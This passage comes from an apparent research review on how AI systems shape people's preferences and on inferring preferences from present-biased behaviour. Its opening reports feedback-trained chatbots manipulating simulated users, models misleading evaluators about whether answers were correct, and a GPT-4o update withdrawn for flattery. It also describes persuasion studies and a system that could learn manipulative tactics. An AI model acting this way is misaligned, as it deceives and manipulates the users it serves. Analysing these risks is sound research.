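All the users were simulated, because repeatedly exposing real people to such a chatbot would be expensive and ethically difficult. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether their answers were correct. There is also evidence from deployment. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users.

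### How far can an AI move people?

An incentive to change people matters only if the system can change them. AI systems are now very good at changing opinions in a single conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and Grok the least.

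Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence per £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

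The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. When limited to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The theorem assumes that a person never switches back, and a single conversation doesn't achieve that. A system would have to keep renewing its influence, which takes more effort, but a personal assistant could do this because, unlike a canvasser, it talks to the same person every day.

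Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. They also point out that it is hard to get people to have long text conversations like those in their study without paying them to take a survey. An assistant that waited for politics to come up might get few chances to argue.

But the researchers told their AI which position to argue for and how. A system that learned from feedback could try many tactics and keep the ones that worked, and it could target tastes or habits that people defend less carefully than their politics.

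Telling people about a persuasion attempt can weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 policy issues where AI had previously been persuasive. Before the chat, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and quoted its instructions. This reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a simple label had little effect. But people can only disclose an aim they know about. Nobody instructed Williams and colleagues' chatbots to manipulate anyone, so a card quoting their instructions would not have revealed any manipulative aim.

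### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran argue that trying to prevent influence is a mistake, because any system that people use regularly will shape what they want. They also think that improvement by every standard would recommend inaction too often to be useful. Their alternative, Constructive Alignment, treats the way people's preferences develop as something to govern directly. The AI maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, but may use only policies that meet certain constraints. They propose five:

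- **Inner coherence:** the AI should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not, at the end, wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI should not make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
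- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Several of these would help in the earlier examples. Epistemic integrity protects Bob if the conspiracy theories are false. Reflective endorsement protects Derek if he is still a poet when he looks back. Bounded influence also allows baselines other than doing nothing, such as a human tutor for an educational system.

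These constraints have gaps. Reflective endorsement relies on the standard the person holds at the end, so it has the same weakness as the final-standard objective, and converting Bob would satisfy it. Kanwal and Tran's version of bounded influence compares the person's *average* expected preferences under the AI and under the baseline. Suppose political views run from −1 to 1 and someone would have stayed at 0. An AI that pushes them to one extreme or the other with equal probability leaves the average at 0, so it passes even though it is certain to make them an extremist. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this.

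A more basic objection is that limits on the size and speed of a change don't establish whether it is good. Carroll and colleagues describe a tired woman whom an AI trainer can nudge to exercise. She dislikes the nudges until she feels energetic, and then wants them. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so if we measured change by these scores, any limit loose enough to allow the trainer would also allow Bob's conversion. Epistemic integrity separates the two cases only because one involves false beliefs.

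It wouldn't help with an assistant that gradually made someone more ambitious and less attached to their friends. The person might have no false beliefs, feel no inner conflict and be glad of the change afterwards. Whether the assistant had done them good would depend on how much ambition and friendship matter in a life, and none of the five constraints settles that.

Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework needs further judgements about which changes are improvements. They add that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence, because leaving that person alone may do more harm than influencing them. They defend the framework because it makes these judgements explicit. This is an advantage over training on clicks or approval, which also favours some changes in people over others, but without anyone having to state or defend the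 choice.

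## What inconsistent behaviour reveals about preferences

Any limit on how far an AI may change someone requires an estimate of what that person wants. Systems usually have to infer this from behaviour, and inconsistent behaviour tends to fit several different accounts of a person's preferences.

Suppose someone takes a reward of 10 now over 16 one step later. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.6 would do this, and so would a present-biased person with β = 0.6 and δ = 1, because both value the later 16 at 9.6. An observer cannot tell the two apart from this choice, however often they see it. The two choose differently if they have to decide one step in advance. The exponential discounter then values the rewards at 6 and 5.76 and still picks the 10, while the present-biased person values them at 6 and 9.6 and picks the 16.

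The advance choice has to be binding. If the present-biased person can change their mind when the time comes, they will take the 10, and an observer who sees only the outcome will again see no difference.

The example gives the rewards' values as 10 and 16, but an observer of a real person sees only which option they chose. A third possibility is that the person doesn't discount at all and valued the later reward at only 9. The observer therefore has to infer the rewards, the discounting and the way of planning together.

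### Working backwards from a biased planner

Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats people's mistakes as random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. Their method instead builds the bias into a model of how people plan, and then runs the model backwards:

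1. List the possible people. Each has a utility for every outcome, beliefs about the world, a discount parameter k, a level of random error and a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated).
2. Work out how likely each possible person is to take each action, using hyperbolic discounting for the naive and sophisticated types.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the actions that the observer actually saw. This measures how well each possible person explains them.
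4. Combine the result with how plausible each person was beforehand, using Bayes' rule.

Suppose the person choosing between the 10 and the 16 is equally likely to be the exponential discounter or the present-biased person, and picks each option with probability proportional to e^value. Both types take the immediate 10 about 60 per cent of the time, so seeing that choice doesn't help tell them apart. When choosing in advance, the exponential discounter picks the 16 with probability 44 per cent and the present-biased person with probability 97 per cent. Seeing the 16 chosen in advance once raises the probability of present bias from 50 to 69 per cent, and seeing it three times raises it to 92 per cent.

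Evans and colleagues' main example is a walk to lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café, but it passes the farther donut branch and she goes in. An error-free planner with fixed tastes would have either continued to the café or gone to the nearer donut branch. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the temptation and eats at the café.

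The same tastes can produce both walks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donut is worth 10 when eaten and −10 a step later, that the café is worth nothing at first and 10 a step later, and that k = 1. The further donut branch is three steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it. At the start, Alice values that branch at 0.5 and the café at 1.4. At the branch's door, she values the donut at 5 and the café at 2.5. Beth foresees this reversal, so she takes a detour that adds two steps but still leaves the café worth 1.1 to her.

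The method infers from Alice's walk that she either makes many random errors or is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a donut, but not so much more that she could have resisted. If the noodle shop is closed, another explanation for Beth's walk is that she was heading there without knowing it was closed. The method assigns each explanation a probability.

In a further test, the same person goes to the donut shop on two walks and to the café on one. Evans and colleagues' method gives a 59 per cent probability that this person prefers the café. A method that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that they prefer donuts and can only treat the café visit as an error.

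Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people the same question, and 54 per cent said the café. They present this as agreement with the method, but with so few people the result is hard to distinguish from an even split. Another of their experiments is more convincing. In it, 120 people who knew that the walker had gone to the café before rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's walk and Beth's. Another 71 people, who saw one of the walks without any history, mentioned false beliefs or a liking for a particular shop more often than temptation. People, too, seem to need some background before they infer that someone gave in to temptation.

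Even close agreement would show only that the method's inferences resemble people's, because Alice and Beth have no real preferences to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human guesses.

### Help that makes things worse

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) shows what can go wrong when an observer ignores the bias. In its example, a person has a fast, automatic system that scores a donut 1 and a kale smoothie 0, and a slow, deliberate system that scores them −1 and 1. The deliberate system decides, but overriding the automatic system carries a penalty equal to a number ψ times the reward that the automatic system loses.

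With ψ = 3, choosing kale now is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and the donut −1, so the person eats the donut. Suppose instead that they order for tomorrow, and the deliberate system has a discount factor of 0.99 per day and the automatic one 0.6. Kale is then worth 0.99 − 1.8 = −0.81 and the donut −0.99, so they order kale.

Peysakhovich simulated such people on a grid containing one donut and one kale smoothie. They walked around the donut when they started far from it and ate it when they started close by. Even with 50 walks from every starting square and the true discount rates, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that they liked donuts, because its model allowed no other explanation for eating one. An assistant relying on that inference would offer a donut to someone who, by the deliberate system's scores, was better off with nothing.

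Inference with the correct two-system model found that only the automatic system favoured donuts. A two-system model could still fail if it was wrong about whether the automatic system anticipates that the deliberate one will override it later. Inference that assumed no anticipation misread the preferences of people who had it, while inference that wrongly assumed anticipation still ranked the preferences correctly.

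The offer counts as harmful only if the deliberate system's scores measure the person's real welfare. Peysakhovich openly assumes they do, and the walks alone can't establish it.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Engineers cannot learn a person's biases and rewards together from behaviour without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018, so they cannot avoid the risk of assuming the wrong bias simply by learning it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues explain the proof in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Any reward function fits the data perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores it and always does exactly what the observer saw. The problem also arises with less contrived planners. Someone who never exercises might dislike exercise and plan well, or love it and always choose the worst available action.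 Further observation cannot distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour.

Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer already knows the rewards in some tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning, then searched for rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour.

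They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around grids, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, with and without random errors. The table gives the true reward that an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | All twelve kinds | Hyperbolic, no random errors | Hyperbolic, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
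| Learned planner, some rewards known | 90 | 91 | 99 |
| Learned planner, assumed near-optimal | 86 | 88 | 76 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 67 | 87 | 52 |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimal planning | 72 | 96 | 48 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that the network's imprecision does more harm than the learning does good. This holds for people who never make random errors, for whom the exact calculation usually does best, but it fails for hyperbolic discounters who make random errors, because the exact calculation does worst for them. In these tests, misjudging how often people make random errors did more harm than using an imprecise planner.

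The grids may also have favoured methods that ignore present bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well whenever a person eventually reaches the best square, since the observer then knows where it is. The preferences of a procrastinator who never reaches it would be much harder to infer.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that people plan near-optimally. When Shah and colleagues left out the step that starts the network off as an optimal planner, planning with the inferred rewards earned roughly nothing. Yet a naive planner's losses can grow exponentially with the length of a task, so the people who most need help with planning may be those who fit this assumption least.

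### What unlimited behaviour leaves open

Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows how the person plans, how they discount, how much random error they make, and the exact probability of every action in every state. Even then, the observer cannot fully determine the person's rewards. The observer can infer from the probabilities only how much better one action seems to the person than another, and that difference mixes immediate rewards with later ones.

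The gym example shows that different preferences can produce the same behaviour. A naive person who weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t) buys a membership and then goes home without exercising. They might want to be fit and have the rewards given earlier, or they might like owning a membership, mildly dislike exercise and get nothing from its benefits.

| | Wants to be fit | Likes owning a membership |
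|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| How good buying seems on day 0 | 1 | 1 |
| How good exercising seems on day 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising if γ = 0.9 | 11 | −1 |

Going home is worth 0 throughout. The two people therefore see the same advantage in any given action, and will do the same things equally often even if they make random errors. But an assistant that plans for them without present bias, using γ = 0.9, should take the first to the gym and leave the second at home.

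On day 1, the person counts half of the benefit, so exercising seems 1 worse than going home whenever its own reward plus half the benefit equals −1. Many combinations of reward and benefit satisfy this. With γ = 0.9, the assistant counts nine tenths of the benefit, so exercise is worthwhile if the benefit is above 2.5, but the person's behaviour doesn't reveal whether the benefit is that large.

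Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is general. For naive and sophisticated planners with Boltzmann-style errors, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the value of every action by the same amount. For any choice of these amounts, one for each state, some reward function produces those changes.

Their most important result concerns an observer who wants to use the inferred rewards with a different discount function. Suppose the two discount functions give the next step different weights relative to the present. Then in nearly every environment where episodes have a maximum length, for each reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. If the discount functions differ only over longer delays, as when one has γ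 = 0.6 and the other has β = 0.6 and δ = 1, Skalse and Abate prove that the problem arises in at least some environments.

Behaviour is therefore enough to copy a present-biased person, but not in general to work out what they would do without the bias.

A rival reward function may be very implausible. Few people join gyms for the pleasure of being members, and Evans and colleagues' method can use such background knowledge through its starting probabilities. This is reasonable, but the background knowledge then determines the answer. The method will misread a person who really does have the unusual preference, and more observations of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

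### Deadlines and discount factors

Economists have studied the narrower problem of whether behaviour reveals β and δ. Tasks with deadlines seem a natural place to start, since present-biased people put things off.

But people without present bias also have reasons to wait. Suppose a tax return takes one hour on 30 per cent of evenings and five hours on the rest, depending on how tired the person is, and there are two evenings left. On average, it will take 3.8 hours tomorrow. Someone without present bias does it tonight if it would take one hour and waits if it would take five. For someone with β = 0.6, tomorrow's 3.8 hours feel like 2.28, so they make the same choice. Both leave it until the deadline 70 per cent of the time.

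Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that this problem is unavoidable if the observer sees only when people finish and the payoff from doing the task is drawn from the same unknown distribution each day. Under these conditions, the chance that someone who hasn't yet finished will do so on a given day never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely, any pattern in which this chance never falls fits any β and practically any δ, for both sophisticated and fully naive people, given a suitable distribution of payoffs. A last-minute rush is therefore not evidence of present bias by itself.

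In one example, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, and the other is sophisticated with β = 0.8. They face slightly different distributions of costs. Their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both have about a 73 per cent chance of paying on the last day if they haven't paid already.

Researchers often get an estimate anyway by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of payoffs. Heidhues and Strack simulated someone with no present bias (β = 1) and an analyst who knew the exact chance of finishing on each day, the true average and spread of the payoffs, and δ, but assumed the wrong shape. Four standard shapes gave estimates of β between 0.56 and 0.82, and some fitted so well that the analyst would have had no sign of the error. The experiments described earlier gave a pooled estimate of 0.75 for rewards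 other than money, which is within that range.

An analyst learns more by asking people each day what they would pay to keep the task open instead of settling it now. If they are waiting for an easy day, the value of waiting should drop quickly as the days run out. In Heidhues and Strack's example, though, every β from 0.82 to 1.28 fits five days of perfect data. Twenty days of data determine β closely, but only if the analyst already knows δ.

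In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) look for situations that change a person's future without changing the value of their current choice. For example, the price of a rival brand of margarine doesn't affect how much a shopper enjoys the brand they buy today, but it helps them predict what they will pay later. How strongly they react to that price shows how much weight they give to the future.

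With only two periods of data, we can identify the product βδ but not β and δ separately. The product is 0.6 for both people in the opening example, if we count the exponential discounter as having β = 1. Three periods can separate β from δ, because a sophisticated person's first choice depends on how they expect to trade off the second period against the third. Abbring and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, only a limited number of pairs of β and δ fit the data. In practice the estimates are imprecise, because the two factors are nearly interchangeable in the equations. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for evidence closer to the reversals that define present bias.

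### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

The most direct evidence of that kind comes from asking people to choose in advance and again when the time comes. In the snack experiment described earlier, the share picking a healthy snack fell from about half to about 20 per cent between the two choices. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that people with no present bias could produce the same figures.

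Suppose that on the day each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling stuffed, in which case the healthy snack is better for them by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy one is better by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should order the healthy snack, which is better by 0.2 on average. If 38 per cent of people don't know and the rest do, about half will order the healthy snack in advance and 20 per cent will want it on the day, with everyone who switches choosing the unhealthy one.

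It is implausible that most people know a week ahead whether they will feel stuffed, so temptation is still the better explanation of the snack choices. The problem is more serious for work, where people do learn how busy or tired they will be. Strack and Taubinsky consider someone who plans to do half of a job in the first period but on average does 45 per cent of the job. These figures are close to those from the Berkeley experiment with transcription and Tetris. The usual assumptions about what people learn between planning and working give a β of 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how quickly the work becomes tiresome. Other assumptions fit the same data exactly but give values from 0.15 to 8.17.

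Strack and Taubinsky also prove that such data can rule out little in principle. Suppose the options lie along a line, like amounts of work, and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the researcher knows the full advance ranking, the data rule out consistent preferences only when some pair of options swaps places every time. They know of no experiment with that result.

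They propose measuring choices against something whose value news won't affect, such as money in the distant future. Suppose we ask a worker how much they would want, payable next year, to do an extra hour. A consistent worker might ask for more or less on the day than they did in advance, but these changes should average out. If workers want $10 when asked a week ahead and an average of $12.50 on the day, this suggests a β of 10/12.5 = 0.8.

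**Demand for commitment** is another possible sign of inconsistency. In the opening example, a sophisticated person with β = 0.6 would pay up to 3.6 in advance to lock in the 16, while the exponential discounter would pay nothing. But naive people also see no need to pay, and even sophisticated people may refuse. Heidhues and Strack show that when a task's difficulty is drawn afresh each day from the same distribution, a present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline, since it would leave fewer chances of an easy day. Refusing a commitment is therefore weak evidence of consistency. Strack and Taubinsky add that combining commitment choices with advance and later choices doesn't remove the problem of news.

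Regret after the event can mislead, even though a smoker's wish to quit seems to reveal what the behaviour conceals. In the opening example, both people could have had the 16 one step after taking the 10. If they give no weight to past pleasures, both will then wish they had waited. A wish expressed beforehand is more useful, because only the present-biased person would say they hoped to hold out for the 16.

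How patient people say they are also depends on their circumstances. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) uses repeated surveys of the same people before an Italian earthquake, and finds that they gave more patient answers when their income was higher. An assistant that asked someone about their long-term wishes before and after a drop in income might therefore mistake the effect of the lower income for a change of mind.

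Varied environments help because explanations that fit the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider point out that Heidhues and Strack's results assume a fixed environment with one deadline. Suppose an accountant offers to take two hours off the tax return, tonight only. On a hard evening it would then take three hours, so the person without present bias would do it at once, because 3 is less than 3.8. The person with β = 0.6 would still wait, because 3 is more than 2.28.

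The same approach works at the gym. If the benefits of exercise came a day later, the person who wants to be fit would value exercising at −6 and become more reluctant, while the one who likes owning a membership would still value it at −1. This assumes that people plan and discount in the same way in both environments. That probably holds for small changes to one task, but the Berkeley participants' present bias about work was almost uncorrelated with their bias about money, so combining evidence from very different parts of life is riskier.

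### The date of a comparison

Engineers who train systems on human comparisons face the same problem, often without noticing it. A comparison records what a person preferred when they made it, and the usual methods don't account for when that was.

Suppose the unfit person from the exercise example, with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, is a rater comparing two plans for Tuesday. One plan is to start exercising that day, and the other is to rest and start on Wednesday. If they compare the plans on Tuesday, they prefer to rest, by 13.5 to 13.25 as before. If they compare them on Monday, they prefer to exercise, by 13.5 to 12.15. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they choose exercise 44 per cent of the time on Tuesday and 79 per cent of the time on Monday, so a system trained on Tuesday's answers will learn to recommend rest.

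Combining comparisons from both dates doesn't solve this. With the rounded snack figures, comparisons made a week ahead give the two snacks equal scores, while comparisons made on the day put the unhealthy snack 1.39 ahead. An equal mixture of the two puts it 0.62 ahead, which matches neither set of answers.

The delay that matters is between the judgement and its consequences. Paid raters who compare two finished clips of a robot, or two answers to somebody else's question, have no immediate reward at stake, so their judgements are probably closer to those people make in advance. Someone who presses thumbs up during a conversation is judging as the self who gets the answer now. A company that moves from paid raters to user feedback could therefore change which self its system serves, even if nobody's preferences have changed. People looking back on their own experience may judge it by its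 peak and its end, which is a path-dependent judgement of the kind discussed earlier.

Engineers could store the delay with each comparison and ask some questions on more than one date. They could then estimate present bias alongside the rewards, though Strack and Taubinsky's warning about news would still apply. If they store only the answers, they can't tell later whether a high score for resting came from someone planning their week or someone deciding what to do right now.

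## Whose standpoint should count

Even if engineers store the date of every answer and work out someone's present bias exactly, they still have to decide which of the person's selves an assistant should serve. In the earlier example of a task with no deadline (a cost of 4 on the day it is done, a benefit of 10 the day after, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9), every self wants the next one to do it. The selves all know the same facts about the task, so more information won't settle the disagreement.

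### Treating present bias as a mistake

Many economists would ignore β. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) admit that their field has no agreed standard of welfare for inconsistent people. They argue for "long-run utility", which judges a plan as the person would have judged it beforehand. β cancels when all the payoffs lie in the future, so long-run utility is exponential discounting with β set to 1.

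By this standard, doing the task today is worth −4 + 9 = 5 and leaving it until tomorrow is worth 4.5, so the person should do it today. The stationary-policy theorem also applies again under the long-run view, because a single exponential discounter replaces the series of selves who disagree with each other.

One argument for the long-run view is that most of a person's selves agree with it. For example, if equal rewards are available on days 10 and 11, the selves of days 0 to 9 all value the later reward at 0.9 times the earlier one, and only the day-10 self values it at 0.45 times. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call this a preponderance criterion and doubt that it works. Counting dates favours the long-run view, but counting the decisions people actually face might favour the short-run view, because people make many choices on the spot. The self in the minority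 also often has to do the work that the other selves want done.

Critics object to the idea that one of the conflicting preferences must be the real one. *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism* (Whitman and Rizzo, 2015) argues that inconsistency, even if it were irrational, wouldn't justify picking one set of preferences as the person's "true" ones. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) discusses a related criticism by the economist Robert Sugden, who thinks that most attempts to correct people's choices rely on a dubious picture of a rational agent inside each person, with hidden preferences that the outer person fails to act on.

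Present bias can arise without any error for an assistant to correct. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a properly forward-looking person cares about their overall well-being on every future date, not just their enjoyment on that date. Suppose today's well-being is today's enjoyment plus 0.45 times tomorrow's well-being, 0.45² times the next day's, and so on. Enjoyment tomorrow then has a weight of 0.45. Enjoyment in two days has a weight of 0.2025 directly and another 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 through tomorrow's well-being, for a total of 0.405. Continuing in this way gives exactly the weights of a present-biased person with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

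### When the impulsive self seems right

A workaholic can spend an evening with their children, which is worth 4 that evening, or at the office, which is worth 5 the next day. When they plan the week, they value the office at 4.5 and the children at 4, so they plan to work. When the evening comes, they value the office at only 2.25, so they go home. On the long-run view, going home is a mistake, and a helpful assistant would keep them at their desk. The same applies to a miser who always plans to save and spends money only when a friend is at the door.

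Regret doesn't clearly favour the planner in such cases. *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) cites research by Ran Kivetz and a co-author, who argue that people who choose the present regret it immediately afterwards, but that after enough time, those who chose the future have regrets instead. Late regrets aren't decisive either, because by then the person no longer has to bear the consequences of indulging.

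A defender of the long-run view could say that the workaholic learns something on the evening itself. If time with the children is worth 6 and the planner underestimated it at 4, going home has the higher long-run utility, 6 to 4.5. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that researchers sometimes confuse present bias with mispredicted tastes. This is a good reply when the planner was wrong, but it doesn't help if the planner was right about the 4 and the two selves disagree only about how much tomorrow matters.

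It therefore seems wrong to treat β as an error everywhere, though in some cases there is separate evidence that it is one. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction when users see things they associate with the drug. They conclude that judgements of an addict's welfare should rely on choices made away from those cues. Nobody has shown a similar malfunction in a parent who leaves work early.

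### Changes that benefit every self

An assistant could avoid taking sides by recommending only Pareto improvements, which make at least one self better off and none worse off. When applying this criterion, economists usually assume that each self cares about the present and future but not the past.

By this standard, the naive person who never does the task is making a mistake. If they did it today, today's self would get 0.5 instead of 0, tomorrow's self would get 10, and no later self would lose anything. But no date for doing the task is better than any other for every self, because moving the date always takes the 10 away from one of them. The stationary policy "always do it" meets the standard, and so does a plan to do the task on day 40.

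This standard leaves much unranked, but the comparisons it does make agree with the long-run view. Kang (2015), in *Welfare criteria for quasi-hyperbolic time preferences*, connects the two standards for quasi-hyperbolic selves. Kang and Wang (2019), in *Pareto criterion and long-term perspective criterion under myopic discounting*, extend the result to a class that includes hyperbolic discounting, and conclude that policies that benefit every self are also better in the long-run sense. However, a policy can be better in the long-run sense without benefiting every self. Moving the task from tomorrow to today raises long-run utility from 4.5 to 5 but leaves today's self worse off by 1.75.

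Another common practice is to judge everything by the first self's preferences, which critics call unfair to the later selves. In *Commitment and Welfare*, Caliendo and Findley (2014) find that this practice agrees with the Pareto standard once the number of selves passes a threshold, which can be as low as three. That makes the practice less one-sided than it looks, though the result doesn't help when the selves want different things, as in a choice between today and tomorrow.

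### Adding up the selves

If some selves must lose, a planner could add up their gains and losses, as a government might do for different citizens. *The Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy, 2000) recommends this even for exponential discounters, because people also discount the past. Most people would rather have finished an unpleasant job last week than face it tonight. Someone who discounts the future would rank whole lives the same way at every age only if an apple they ate at three mattered more to them now than one they could eat today. Caplin and Leahy call judging a whole life by the current self's preferences alone a "dictatorship of the present".

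Suppose we weight the day-k self's utility by δ^k and add up all the selves, each of whom ignores the past. The day-t self counts a reward on day t in full, which contributes δ^t. An earlier self, on day k, gives the reward a weight of βδ^(t−k), and multiplying by δ^k turns this into βδ^t. There are t earlier selves, so the total weight is δ^t + tβδ^t, or δ^t(1 + βt). With δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the first three days look like this:

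| Reward on | From the day-0 self | From the day-1 self | From the day-2 self | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Day 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Day 2 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.81 | 1.62 |

Although every self is impatient, the sum gives tomorrow more weight than today because more selves look ahead to tomorrow. The total weight rises to 2.15 on days 7 and 8 and then falls.

With these weights, the best day to do the task is day 6, which scores 13.0 compared with 9.5 for doing it today. The plan is dynamically consistent because each calendar date's weight never changes. But it isn't stationary, since the person waits on day 5 and acts on day 6 even though the task is still undone on both days. In general, such a planner's best plan depends on the date. The planner must also keep counting selves who are already in the past. If it dropped them and restarted the sum every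 morning, it would plan each time to do the task six days later, and so would never do it.

Other weights on the selves do give a stationary optimum. If we weight the day-k self by (δ(1−β))^k, the first three selves have weights of 1, 0.45 and 0.2025. A reward on day 1 then has a total weight of 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, and one on day 2 has 0.405 + 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.81, which are the long-run weights. Long-run utility is therefore a weighted sum of the selves' utilities with a positive weight on each, so any change that benefits all of them must increase it.

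Caplin and Leahy consider choosing the weights so that the planner discounts at a constant rate, but many constant rates are possible. If people discount by 5 per cent a year and ignore the past, a planner who gives each later year's self only a twentieth of the first self's weight doesn't discount at all. Consistency doesn't determine which rate is fair, and mathematical convenience would be an odd basis for deciding how much a person's later selves matter.

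It is also unclear whether the selves' utilities are the right things to add. Caplin and Leahy distinguish two ways to interpret them. If people enjoy looking forward to a reward and remembering it, they benefit on several dates, so it makes sense to count the reward several times. If they enjoy it only when it arrives, the earlier selves' weights are only opinions about how to trade off one date against another, and adding them up treats those opinions as though they were pleasures.

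### Counting only choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel try to do without hidden preferences or measures of pleasure. In their approach, option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the decision is arranged. If the choices conflict, neither option ranks above the other. They prove that this rule never produces a cycle. It also never ranks an available alternative above the option a person chose, provided the analyst has agreed to count that choice. Of all the rules with this second property, theirs ranks the most pairs of options.

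For a present-biased person, that still isn't many. Suppose the person with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 can have 10 tomorrow or a larger reward in ten days. Today's self prefers the larger reward if it is more than about 26. But by Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the larger reward is better only if it is more than about 13,000. The day-9 self would accept a little over 45 per cent of the reward to have it a day sooner, the day-8 self would accept a similar cut, and so on. Nine such decisions could reduce a reward of about 13,000 to 10. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that, with short periods such as days, their rule may be useful for assessing brief procrastination but not saving for retirement.

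They suggest leaving out some choices so that the rule can rank more options. The clearest candidates are choices in which people misunderstand their options, as when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way and step in front of a car. They also consider leaving out decisions made in stages and keeping only those that settle a whole plan at once. In that case, when someone has an ordinary budget to spend over time, the only plan that no other plan improves on is the first self's favourite.

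The resolute plan is the one the first self prefers, so under quasi-hyperbolic discounting the plan can follow a stationary policy from the second step onwards. If the first period is very short, this plan is almost the same as the long-run one. But the first self's preference decides the plan only because later selves can't choose what happened before them, and so never get to choose a whole plan. This limit on their choices gives no reason to think the first self is wiser.

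### When ideals change

The first self's view looks even weaker when values change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all interest in music and decided to become a physicist. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place to study physics. By her first self's values, she should join the band, but it's hard to see why she should live by an ambition she no longer has.

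According to the present-aim theory, which Derek Parfit examined in 1984, people have most reason to do what best serves the aims they have *now*, so she should study physics. Parfit defended the theory against people who think reason requires self-interest. They say other people's aims needn't guide me because those aims aren't mine. I could likewise say my future aims needn't guide me because they aren't mine yet.

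If each self acts only on its own aims, though, they can all end up worse off, as with the cinema coupon. The theory also provides no fixed evaluator for whom a stationary policy could be best. If present-biased selves follow the theory with foresight, they arrive at a sophisticated policy, which in the task example is either randomised or dependent on the date.

Another of Parfit's cases suggests that the present self's preferences shouldn't always take priority. In Pettigrew's version, a young Russian count will inherit large estates and wants the peasants to have them. He signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can cancel. Because he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. When his father dies years later, he asks her to cancel the document.

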